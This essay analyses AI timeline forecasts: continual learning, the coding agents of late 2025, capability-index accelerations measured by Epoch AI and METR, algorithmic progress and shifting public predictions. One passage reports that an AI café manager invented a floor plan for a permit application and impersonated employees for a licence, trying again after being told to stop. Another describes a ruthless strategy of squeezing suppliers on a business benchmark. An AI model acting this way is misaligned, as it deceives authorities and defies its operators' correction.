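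**Updating the weights** comes closest to what people mean by learning, but new lessons can damage old ones because the same weights hold both. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Suppose L_old measures the model's error on things it already knew and L_new its error on a new lesson. Training takes a small step of size η in the direction that reduces L_new fastest. To a first approximation, the old error then changes by

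−η (∇L_old · ∇L_new),

where each gradient ∇ is the direction in which changing the weights raises that error fastest. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and the old error falls as well. If they conflict, the product is negative and the model gets worse at something it could do before. Developers can mix old examples into the training to prevent this, but then every update costs more.

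A model that keeps changing also raises a safety problem, because the version in use is no longer the one its developer tested. A possible compromise is to let the model adapt in context during the day and periodically train what it learned into its weights. Kokotajlo describes a crude form of this in the AI 2027 story, where a company fine-tunes its model every week, and later every day, on more and more data from real work.

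### Near, gradual or unnecessary

People at Anthropic have been the most optimistic about continual learning. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel.

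*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, written outside the AI companies, argues that recent research has brought learning in the weights closer than most people assume. The argument holds only if the techniques work at much larger scale and no other major obstacle appears. Douglas's prediction has less than three months left to come true. In July, Wiblin wrote that, as far as he could tell, there had been no progress at all on continual learning. Anthropic could have unpublished results, but its public statements don't describe a method that outsiders could assess.

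Patel himself now expects continual learning to improve in small steps. In December 2025, he compared it to learning within the context window, which GPT-3 made famous in 2020 and which developers are still improving. He predicted that a company would release something called continual learning in 2026 and that it would be real progress, but that reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years. He therefore no longer expected the first company to make the breakthrough to pull far ahead of its competitors. If progress does come in steps, the bottleneck in a forecast would also ease gradually rather than disappear on a single date.

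The same essay, reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, cites as evidence that the companies were paying suppliers to build practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't.

The argument omits a third possibility, which is that companies may be able to train models in advance in the skills that AI research requires, then use automated researchers to work on the rest. Kokotajlo and Greenblatt both expect something like this. The spending would then make sense even if models were still poor at learning on the job when AI research was automated.

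### The coding agents of late 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Within weeks, many programmers who used it in Claude Code reported that agents had become good enough to take over substantial projects. Some posted entire games and applications that Claude had built over 10 or 20 hours from one short prompt.

In an October interview, Karpathy expected to wait a decade for agents. *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* cites that interview alongside his post of 26 December, in which he compared the new tools to a magnitude 9 earthquake in his profession. By February he thought, with some qualifications, that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (Willison, 2026). The models had become better at staying coherent and persisting through large tasks.

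Wiblin was surprised too, because nobody had removed the bottlenecks that Patel's guests had spent the autumn discussing. The best explanation he has found is that scaling and reinforcement learning worked again. As models improved, they made fewer mistakes at each step, until delegating a well-specified task was faster than doing it oneself.

On this explanation, steady progress can feel like a sudden breakthrough. Raising an agent's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.7% doubles its chance of completing 100 steps without an error, from 37% to 74%, so a tool that usually failed now usually works. In January, Willison, a programmer who writes about these tools, described the change as small improvements that crossed "an invisible capability line".

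Real agents can also correct errors, which helps most when the result is easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes Greenblatt's experiments with easily checked software projects. The model first writes tests and then keeps changing the program until it passes them, so it can usually recover from a bad decision. On two projects that he estimated would take people between 3 and 30 years, his agents made what looked like 3 to 12 months of progress. For projects that need few new ideas, he put the 50% time horizon between a month and several years, perhaps 20 times as long as on METR's tasks.

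These results led Greenblatt to raise his estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. But on a research problem that others had already worked on extensively, the agents made only a few days to a little over a week of progress. They were poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue. Greenblatt thinks this kind of judgement is improving much more slowly than the general ability to carry out tasks.

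Software may need continual learning less than other work does. The code, tests and documentation stay in the project, where the model can read them in a new session. Within a session, the model can learn immediately from a failed test what went wrong. An agent can therefore benefit from earlier work without changes to its weights. Patel partly allowed for this in June 2025, when he wrote that text summaries would be fragile outside software engineering.

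### What happens in messier jobs

Most jobs offer no such tests, and their records are scattered or were never kept. Wiblin collected the evidence available as of July 2026 on how models perform in such jobs. The table also includes GDPval, OpenAI's set of well-defined professional tasks, for contrast.

| Test | Result by July 2026 | Main weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval: short tasks from 44 occupations | Graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time | AI did the grading, and the tasks are clearly specified |
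| Vending-Bench 2: a simulated vending machine business | About $10,000 from a start of $500; a good human might make over $60,000 | The best strategy is strange and ruthless |
| AA-Briefcase: a simulated month of office work | The best model completed everything in about 3% of tasks | The figure ignores partial success |
| AI Village: real projects run by groups of models | $2,000 raised for charity; 23 people at an event in a park | The models, projects and tools kept changing |
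| Andon Labs café, Stockholm | Bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months | One new café, with no human manager for comparison |
| Andon Labs shop, San Francisco | Bank balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in three months | Most of the loss was rent |

Progress on GDPval was fast. In September 2025, the best models beat human professionals on about 40% of its tasks. But a job also includes the work between well-specified tasks, which the other tests are meant to cover.

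On Vending-Bench 2, the winning strategy is to persuade suppliers to sell their stock for almost nothing and then sell only items with very high margins, such as family-sized bags of crisps. Some recent models earned less because their developers had trained them to behave more ethically, so a lower score does not always mean a loss of ability.

Andon Labs put a model in charge of a real café in Stockholm and another real business, a shop in San Francisco, and let it hire staff, order supplies and deal with the authorities at each. Mona, the café's manager, found electricity and broadband suppliers, supervised two baristas over Slack and sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries. It also sometimes missed the deadline for ordering food, bought 120 eggs when the café had no way to cook them, and invented a floor plan for a permit application. Luna, the shop's manager, handled daily operations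 fairly well but did almost no long-term strategic planning.

Wiblin considers it a partial success that the businesses operate at all, since most new cafés run by people also fail. The results on messy work are his one clear reason in 2026 for expecting AGI later. If either business became profitable competing against humans, he would take that as strong evidence that AI was close to doing entire jobs.

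It isn't clear that a lack of continual learning caused these failures. A calendar with reminders, which is ordinary scaffolding, might prevent the missed orders. Luna's neglect of strategy and the weak play on Vending-Bench 2 look more like poor judgement, the weakness that Greenblatt found in research. When Andon Labs caught Mona impersonating an employee to apply for an alcohol licence and told it to stop, Mona tried again under another employee's name. It may have failed to learn from the feedback, but it could equally have been pursuing its goal despite the feedback.

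A better test would keep the same model in charge for a year and check whether it did better in the second six months than in the first. Neither a falling bank balance nor a higher score from a newer model can show whether a model improves with experience.

### Necessary for which milestone

Coding agents have shown that a model can complete large, well-specified programming projects without continual learning, so it was a mistake to expect useful coding agents only once models had it. This weakens Karpathy's forecast the most, because part of what he expected to take a decade took about two months. But he was forecasting more than a good programmer, and agents still can't do everything an intern does.

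Patel's main forecast was 2032 for an AI that learns any white-collar job as a person would. AI's success in software doesn't refute that forecast, because software work seldom requires this ability and success there is only weak evidence about it. The success does count against his broader claim that learning on the job is most of what makes a worker useful, because more skill at the start was a good enough substitute for some valuable work.

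The limits of this substitution are uncertain. Developers can train a model in advance on anything that is similar across companies, such as accounting rules or common software, but not on one employer's unwritten preferences or a particular client's dislike of phone calls. These have to be learned on the job, although better notes or regular fine-tuning might be enough for many of them.

In January 2026, Wiblin would have been shocked by fully automated AI research in 2027 and thought it began to be plausible in 2029 or 2030. In July, he could imagine it in 2027 and found it plausible in 2028. But he still saw a real chance that it wouldn't arrive until the mid-2030s, partly because models may lack crucial abilities that current training can't easily provide, such as original insight and learning from few examples. Nobody outside the companies knows how much reinforcement learning on coding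 improves performance on work that is hard to check. If it helps a lot, these worries could become much less important.

For automated coding, there is now little reason to add a delay for continual learning. AI research is a harder case because it depends on judgement, and experiments may take weeks to produce results. The case for adding a delay is strongest for replacing office workers in general. Even there, the length of the delay depends on which milestone comes first. If AI automates its own research before it can learn on the job, Kokotajlo expects that ability to follow within months, whereas Patel estimates it could take until the 2030s.

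## Jumps or a steady trend: the cases compared

Some of these forecasts treat unhobbling as a stream of improvements with an average rate, while others treat it as an event that either has happened or hasn't. If gains are part of a steady trend, a forecaster can extend the trend in past data, which already includes them. If they come in rare jumps, she also has to guess when the next one will come. The table compares the six cases.

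| Case | Limit | Gain or delay | Cost | Absorbed by later models? | Effect on a date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancements in the 2023 survey | Answering at once, without tools or checks | 5x to 30x on suitable benchmarks (measured) | Under 10% of pretraining; up to about 200x inference | Partly | One-off gains; SaferAI turned them into a growth rate |
| Aschenbrenner's remote worker | Little thinking, no computer use, poor memory | About 3 OOMs from longer thinking (assumed) | About $180 for three months of thinking at GPT-4's launch price | Thinking and computer use, yes; memory, uncertain | One-off gain and necessary abilities |
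| Scaffolds | No way to act, or a harness that discards earlier work | 8 points for GPT-4 on METR's tasks, 36 for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 (measured) | Engineering time, sometimes more model calls | Mostly | One-off gain, mainly for near dates |
| Reasoning models | Short, untrained chains of thought | About 10x (measured) | Under 20% more training; longer thinking on every answer | Yes, now standard | One-off gain, perhaps faster growth |
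| AI 2027's gaps | Seven differences between a benchmark and an engineer's job | 33 to 75 months at the 2024 pace (assumed) | Not estimated | Not applicable | Necessary abilities, one after another |
| Continual learning | No lasting improvement on the job | Until about 2028, or into the 2030s (assumed) | Unknown | Not yet available | Necessary ability |

The measured gains are all improvements on particular tests. When a forecast depends on models gaining a necessary ability, the time it allows for this is somebody's judgement. Nobody has directly measured whether a single technique made later progress faster. Reasoning models are the most likely technique to have done so, and because every leading developer adopted them within months, any effect on the rate of progress should be visible in the combined record of all models.

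### The bend in 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looks for such an effect in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a new record. It then fitted two connected straight lines to the records, one for the earlier period and one for the later. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the point where the lines meet and chose the one that left the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year after it.

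Two lines nearly always fit data better than one because they have more parameters, so Epoch AI compared the fits using two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. The two-line fit came out ahead by about 13 to 1 on the milder criterion and about 6 to 1 on the stricter one. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the two-line fit scored better in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on the criterion. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3x to 3.1x, so growth probably accelerated, but by an uncertain amount.

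METR's time horizons show a similar change. Epoch AI found that they began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates the start of the faster trend to February or March 2024, months before OpenAI released the preview of o1 in September. It also points out that several models without built-in reasoning are already on the faster trend. The ECI's bend also appears to predate the preview, since its 90% interval ends on 19 August 2024.

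The method may be partly responsible for the early date. Because the two lines have to meet, they can't represent a sudden jump. If reasoning models brought both a jump and a steeper slope, the fit has to start the steeper line early to reach the higher level in time. Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to reasoning and ordinary models, using data up to September 2026. The slopes are about 14.2 and 6.4 points a year, and in mid-September 2024 the reasoning line was already 4.7 points higher. Extended backwards, the lines cross

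4.7 / (14.2 − 6.4) ≈ 0.6 years

earlier, in February 2024. A jump in September could therefore look like a bend in the spring.

But ordinary models were also improving faster. In the same data, the best of them gained only 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4's release, then 11 points in the year to February 2025. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points in either direction, and it may have been far ahead of the trend. Even so, the 11-point gain is hard to explain if reasoning was the only thing that changed.

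Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides a stronger test, because it judges each curve by how well it predicts the results of models it wasn't fitted to. Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to the early part of each record, tested them on the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated this. It did so for the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

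On the first three measures, the best predictions came from fitting separate lines to reasoning and ordinary models, with a one-off jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep afterwards. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, including one that becomes infinite at a finite date, so these data aren't enough to tell which curve is right. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI had already cautioned that a single breakpoint is a simplification and that real accelerations might be more continuous.

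WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without external tools, and developers haven't concentrated on those conditions in recent training. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to reliably detect a change in the trend. Still, the three measures that did accelerate consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

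The separate lines also allow a rough comparison of the jump and the steeper slope. The jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the slower pace. Epoch AI's 10x estimate for reasoning models is similar, equal to one year of progress if effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year. By September 2026, the difference in slopes had added another 15.6 points. The jump therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the total difference, assuming ordinary models would have stayed on their old line, which is doubtful. For any date more than a year or so away, whether the steeper slope lasts matters more than the jump.

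None of this proves that reasoning training caused the change. Within the same few months, developers began to use more inference compute, did more reinforcement learning and had models write out their reasoning. Spending was also rising. Steady exponential growth in compute would tend to produce a straight line on the index, so spending can explain a bend only if it began to grow faster or if developers moved it to something more productive, such as reinforcement learning.

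The agreement between the ECI and METR's time horizon is also weaker evidence than it looks. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks depend heavily on the models that exist when they are built. People tend to build tests around what current models can almost do, and developers then train for the same kinds of task. Progress on two measures built this way can change pace at the same time even if progress on abilities outside the tests stays steady.

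### Mythos, a jump from a larger model

Anthropic's models had progressed steadily for two years on the company's own version of the ECI. With Mythos Preview, they then made about six months' worth of progress in three months. Wiblin found the graph of this jump the most shocking in the hundreds of pages Anthropic published with the model, because AGI would arrive twice as fast if the new pace continued.

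Two months later, its successor appeared to be back on the old pace, even though Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos heavily in their research. Wiblin's explanation is that Anthropic had trained a much larger model from scratch, rumoured to have perhaps five times as many parameters as the previous generation. The model was ahead of schedule because Anthropic had reached that size earlier than expected from past trends.

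If so, the sharpest jump in this record came from scaling and had little to do with unhobbling. Wiblin expects similar jumps every year or two, whenever a developer trains a new largest model. If each jump adds three months of progress and they come 18 months apart, developers make 21 months of progress every 18 months, 17% faster than the pace between jumps. A trend fitted over several such cycles already includes the jumps, but one fitted only to the periods between them underestimates the pace of progress.

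Wiblin warned in July that he had only two data points. In November, METR published an analysis with many more, after an 11-week investigation for which Anthropic gave it access to internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data included three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October.

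Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI) that the public models alone could support a jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old rate. He argues that this reading fails once the internal models are included.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research, mostly to assist people. METR considers that share very uncertain and says the overall speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3x to 3x. The index covers easily checked tasks, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the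 research.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research. He defends the redactions by saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

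If METR is right, this is faster growth, and unhobbling probably contributed. A model that couldn't run code or work through a long problem would be a poor research assistant. But stronger base models also make better assistants, and a benchmark index can't measure how much of the growth came from each.

### A few inventions that pay off for years

A single invention can also produce what looks like a steady trend. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared a modern transformer with one that lacked the improvements made since 2017, and with an LSTM, the older type of network that transformers replaced. In one of its experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from 6.3x to 26x as the training run became about thirty times larger.

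Between those two points, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the advantage by about 2.6. If this continued and training compute grew by 4.5x a year, the measured advantage would grow by almost 1.9x a year, even with no new inventions after the transformer. An analyst who looked only at how much compute models needed could easily mistake this growth for a constant flow of new ideas.

The combined gain since the LSTM, extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP (roughly the scale of GPT-3's training), is more than 20,000x, or 2.23x a year. Epoch AI attributes most of it to the switch to transformers and to a correction in 2022, when researchers found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of training data. The benefit of both changes grows with scale. The other changes the study examined contributed very little.

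The evidence for this is thin. The largest run used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the estimate relies on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude, and the dependence on scale may change over that range. The study also leaves out better data and post-training, where most unhobbling takes place.

Steven Byrnes reaches a similar view in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), though he warns that he is no expert on training language models. He thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer itself, have probably added less than 10x since 2018. He credits 2x to 3x of this to mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token, and less than 1.5x to five other well-known changes combined.

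Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, which is 600 times less. He suggests that cheaper hardware might account for 6x, better learning algorithms for 5x, hardware-specific engineering for 2.5x and better data for 8x. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

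Byrnes puts human feedback, reasoning and tools in a separate category, which he considers important but doesn't think "efficiency" can describe. The 2023 survey left many scaffolds without a figure for a similar reason. On this view, even a perfect measurement of training efficiency would capture little of the history of unhobbling.

People inside the companies give higher estimates. Byrnes quotes Dario Amodei's 2025 guess that algorithmic progress was about 4x a year. Amodei said every frontier company regularly finds small improvements of about 1.2x, sometimes one of 2x and occasionally one of 10x. Byrnes suspects some double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips and the share of their capacity it can use drops from 60% to 40%. If its engineers bring the share back to 60%, they have made a 1.5x improvement. But an outsider who has already counted all the new chips as extra compute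 shouldn't count that improvement again as algorithmic progress.

At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025, including the effect of post-training. This catch-up rate differs from the rate at which the frontier advances, because a later developer can train on the outputs of a stronger model. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, this kind of imitation kept 97% of a model's capabilities with 3% of the original training compute. But somebody first had to train the stronger model, so forecasters can't use a catch-up rate to predict when a model will first gain a new ability.

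### How a pass-or-fail score creates a jump

The choice of measure can make the same progress look gradual or sudden. In the earlier example of a 100-step task, a small gain in accuracy per step doubled an agent's chance of success. In general, if the chance of an error on each step is e, the chance of completing n steps is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

The table shows what happens if each new generation of the agent halves its error rate. It assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one.

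| Error per step (illustrative) | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps | Length with 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 66% | 2% | 0% | 17 steps |
| 2% | 82% | 13% | 0% | 34 steps |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0% | 69 steps |
| 0.5% | 95% | 61% | 1% | 138 steps |
| 0.25% | 98% | 78% | 8% | 277 steps |
| 0.125% | 99% | 88% | 29% | 554 steps |

Each row is the same improvement over the one above it. On ten-step tasks alone, progress appears to be slowing down. On 100-step tasks, the agent goes from almost useless to fairly dependable in three generations, and on 1,000-step tasks there seems to be no progress for a long time. The task length at which the agent succeeds half the time doubles steadily throughout, which is one reason METR's time horizon is a better measure for detecting a real change in pace.

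The coding agents of late 2025 fit this explanation well. Claude Opus 4.5, which changed many programmers' minds, scored 150 on the ECI, no higher than GPT-5, released three and a half months earlier. It was behind the frontier on this broad index, since Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro, released six days before Opus 4.5, a score of 153.

The ECI covers many subjects, and Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, so METR's tasks are a fairer comparison. In the data Epoch AI used, GPT-5 had a time horizon of 137 minutes. If horizons double every four months, the best model in late November should have reached about 255 minutes, and METR measured 289 for Opus 4.5. The confidence interval runs from under two hours to more than twenty, so the model may have been well above or below the trend. But the central estimate is little evidence of a jump as large as users felt.

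Their experience was still real, because a programmer can change how she works within a week once delegating becomes worthwhile. Many milestones in timelines are also pass-or-fail, such as whether an AI can replace a company's coding staff. A forecaster can extrapolate the trend in a smooth measure to estimate when AI will cross such a threshold, but still has to guess where the threshold is.

### Many small gains or a few large ones

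Progress can be steady on average even when each source of it runs out. Wiblin describes AI companies as scaling up one method until the returns diminish and then finding another. They moved from pretraining to human feedback and then to reasoning. The overall trend stays steady as long as the next method is ready in time, which nobody can guarantee.

A simple model shows how much the size of the steps matters. Suppose unhobbling adds 1 OOM a year on average. In one version, ten small gains of 0.1 OOM arrive each year, and in the other, a single gain of 1 OOM does. The gains arrive at random and independently of each other, which statisticians call a Poisson process. If each gain has size g and λ of them arrive per year on average, then after t years

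average total = gλt, standard deviation = g√(λt).

After four years, both versions average 4 OOMs in total. The standard deviation is 0.1 × √40 ≈ 0.6 OOM with small gains and 1 × √4 = 2 OOMs with large ones. With large gains, the four-year total has about a 24% chance of being 2 OOMs or less and a 21% chance of being 6 or more. With small gains, the chance of each is well under 1%.

The next table applies this to a milestone that needs 4 OOMs of such gains.

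| Years until the milestone (illustrative) | Ten gains a year of 0.1 OOM | One gain a year of 1 OOM |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Median | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 80% interval | 3.2 to 4.8 | 1.7 to 6.7 |

Going from small gains to large ones moves the median by less than four months but makes the interval about three times as wide. A forecaster who decides that unhobbling comes in jumps should therefore mostly widen her interval in both directions, and has no general reason to move her median much closer.

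Large gains also make the average rate harder to estimate. Someone who has seen 40 small gains in four years can be fairly confident the rate is between 7 and 14 a year. Someone who has seen four large ones can say only that it is probably between 0.25 and 2.5 a year. Even the wider interval in the table is too narrow, because it assumes the forecaster knows the rate.

Amodei's description suggests a mixture of frequent small gains and rare large ones. To illustrate with invented frequencies, suppose a typical year brings two gains of 1.2x, a 2x gain comes every other year, and a 10x gain comes about three times a decade. Together these average about 4x a year, the rate he gave. The 10x gains then supply about half of the progress but 84% of its variance, so most of the uncertainty comes from events too rare for anyone to have observed many.

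The model leaves out several things that affect the spread. Training compute grows more steadily than inventions arrive, so a forecast that includes both is less uncertain than the one in the table. Inventions that become more valuable with scale also smooth the path, because their gains arrive over years. But gains aren't independent, which widens the spread. One good idea may make others possible, and a missing prerequisite may delay several at once. The average total is also the wrong measure for a necessary ability, since ten small gains elsewhere may not replace it.

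### How public forecasts moved

Forecasters have changed their dates a great deal since 2024, though they would have changed them little if they had simply followed the measured trend. Wiblin recalls that short timelines spread quickly through the AI world after o1 and o3. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in January 2025 that his company knew how to build AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought it was probably three to five years away, and Amodei expected a "country of geniuses in a data centre" within two to three years.

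During 2025, the Metaculus forecast for strong AGI slipped by more than two years, to November 2033. Wiblin says sentiment in the second half of 2025 became more pessimistic than before reasoning models existed. Yet between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5.2 Pro a year later, the best ECI score rose by more than 12 points, about twice the yearly gain on Epoch AI's trend for ordinary models. GPT-5 was almost exactly on the trend for reasoning models, but the public considered it a flop.

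Forecasts then shifted back toward earlier dates, while the best score again rose at close to the trend rate. It gained another 7.4 points from December 2025 to June 2026, or about 15 a year. Wiblin shortened his own timeline by about a year and thought this was typical of the people he reads. In April, the AI Futures Project also moved its dates earlier. In December it had moved them later, mostly because of changes to its model.

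Forecasters can have good reasons to change a date while the trend stays the same, because they should respond to the difference between what happened and what they expected. People who had expected reasoning training to carry over to messier work had reason to choose later dates when it didn't, even though models were still improving quickly. Wiblin applied the same rule in 2026. He counted useful agents as a reason to shorten his timeline, because they arrived about a year earlier than he might have guessed, but not the rapid doubling of METR's time horizon, which he had expected.

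But some of the movement was hard to justify from the measurements. Expectations of a slowdown in 2026 depended partly on the claim that longer thinking was becoming too expensive, which Wiblin later largely withdrew. He also says he isn't confident in his explanation for the pessimism of 2025. The programmers' reaction to Opus 4.5 followed the usefulness of one product more closely than any broad measure of capability, though it corrected a mistake about how soon such agents would be practical.

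METR's November report gave forecasters a different kind of evidence, a change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz reports that it led many people to shorten their timelines. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. If a milestone is four years away at the old pace, a lasting doubling of that pace would bring it to two years away. A single step worth three months, like the one Wiblin saw in Mythos, would bring it only three months closer. But the evidence for the doubling comes from one company, and from an index of tasks that are easy to check.
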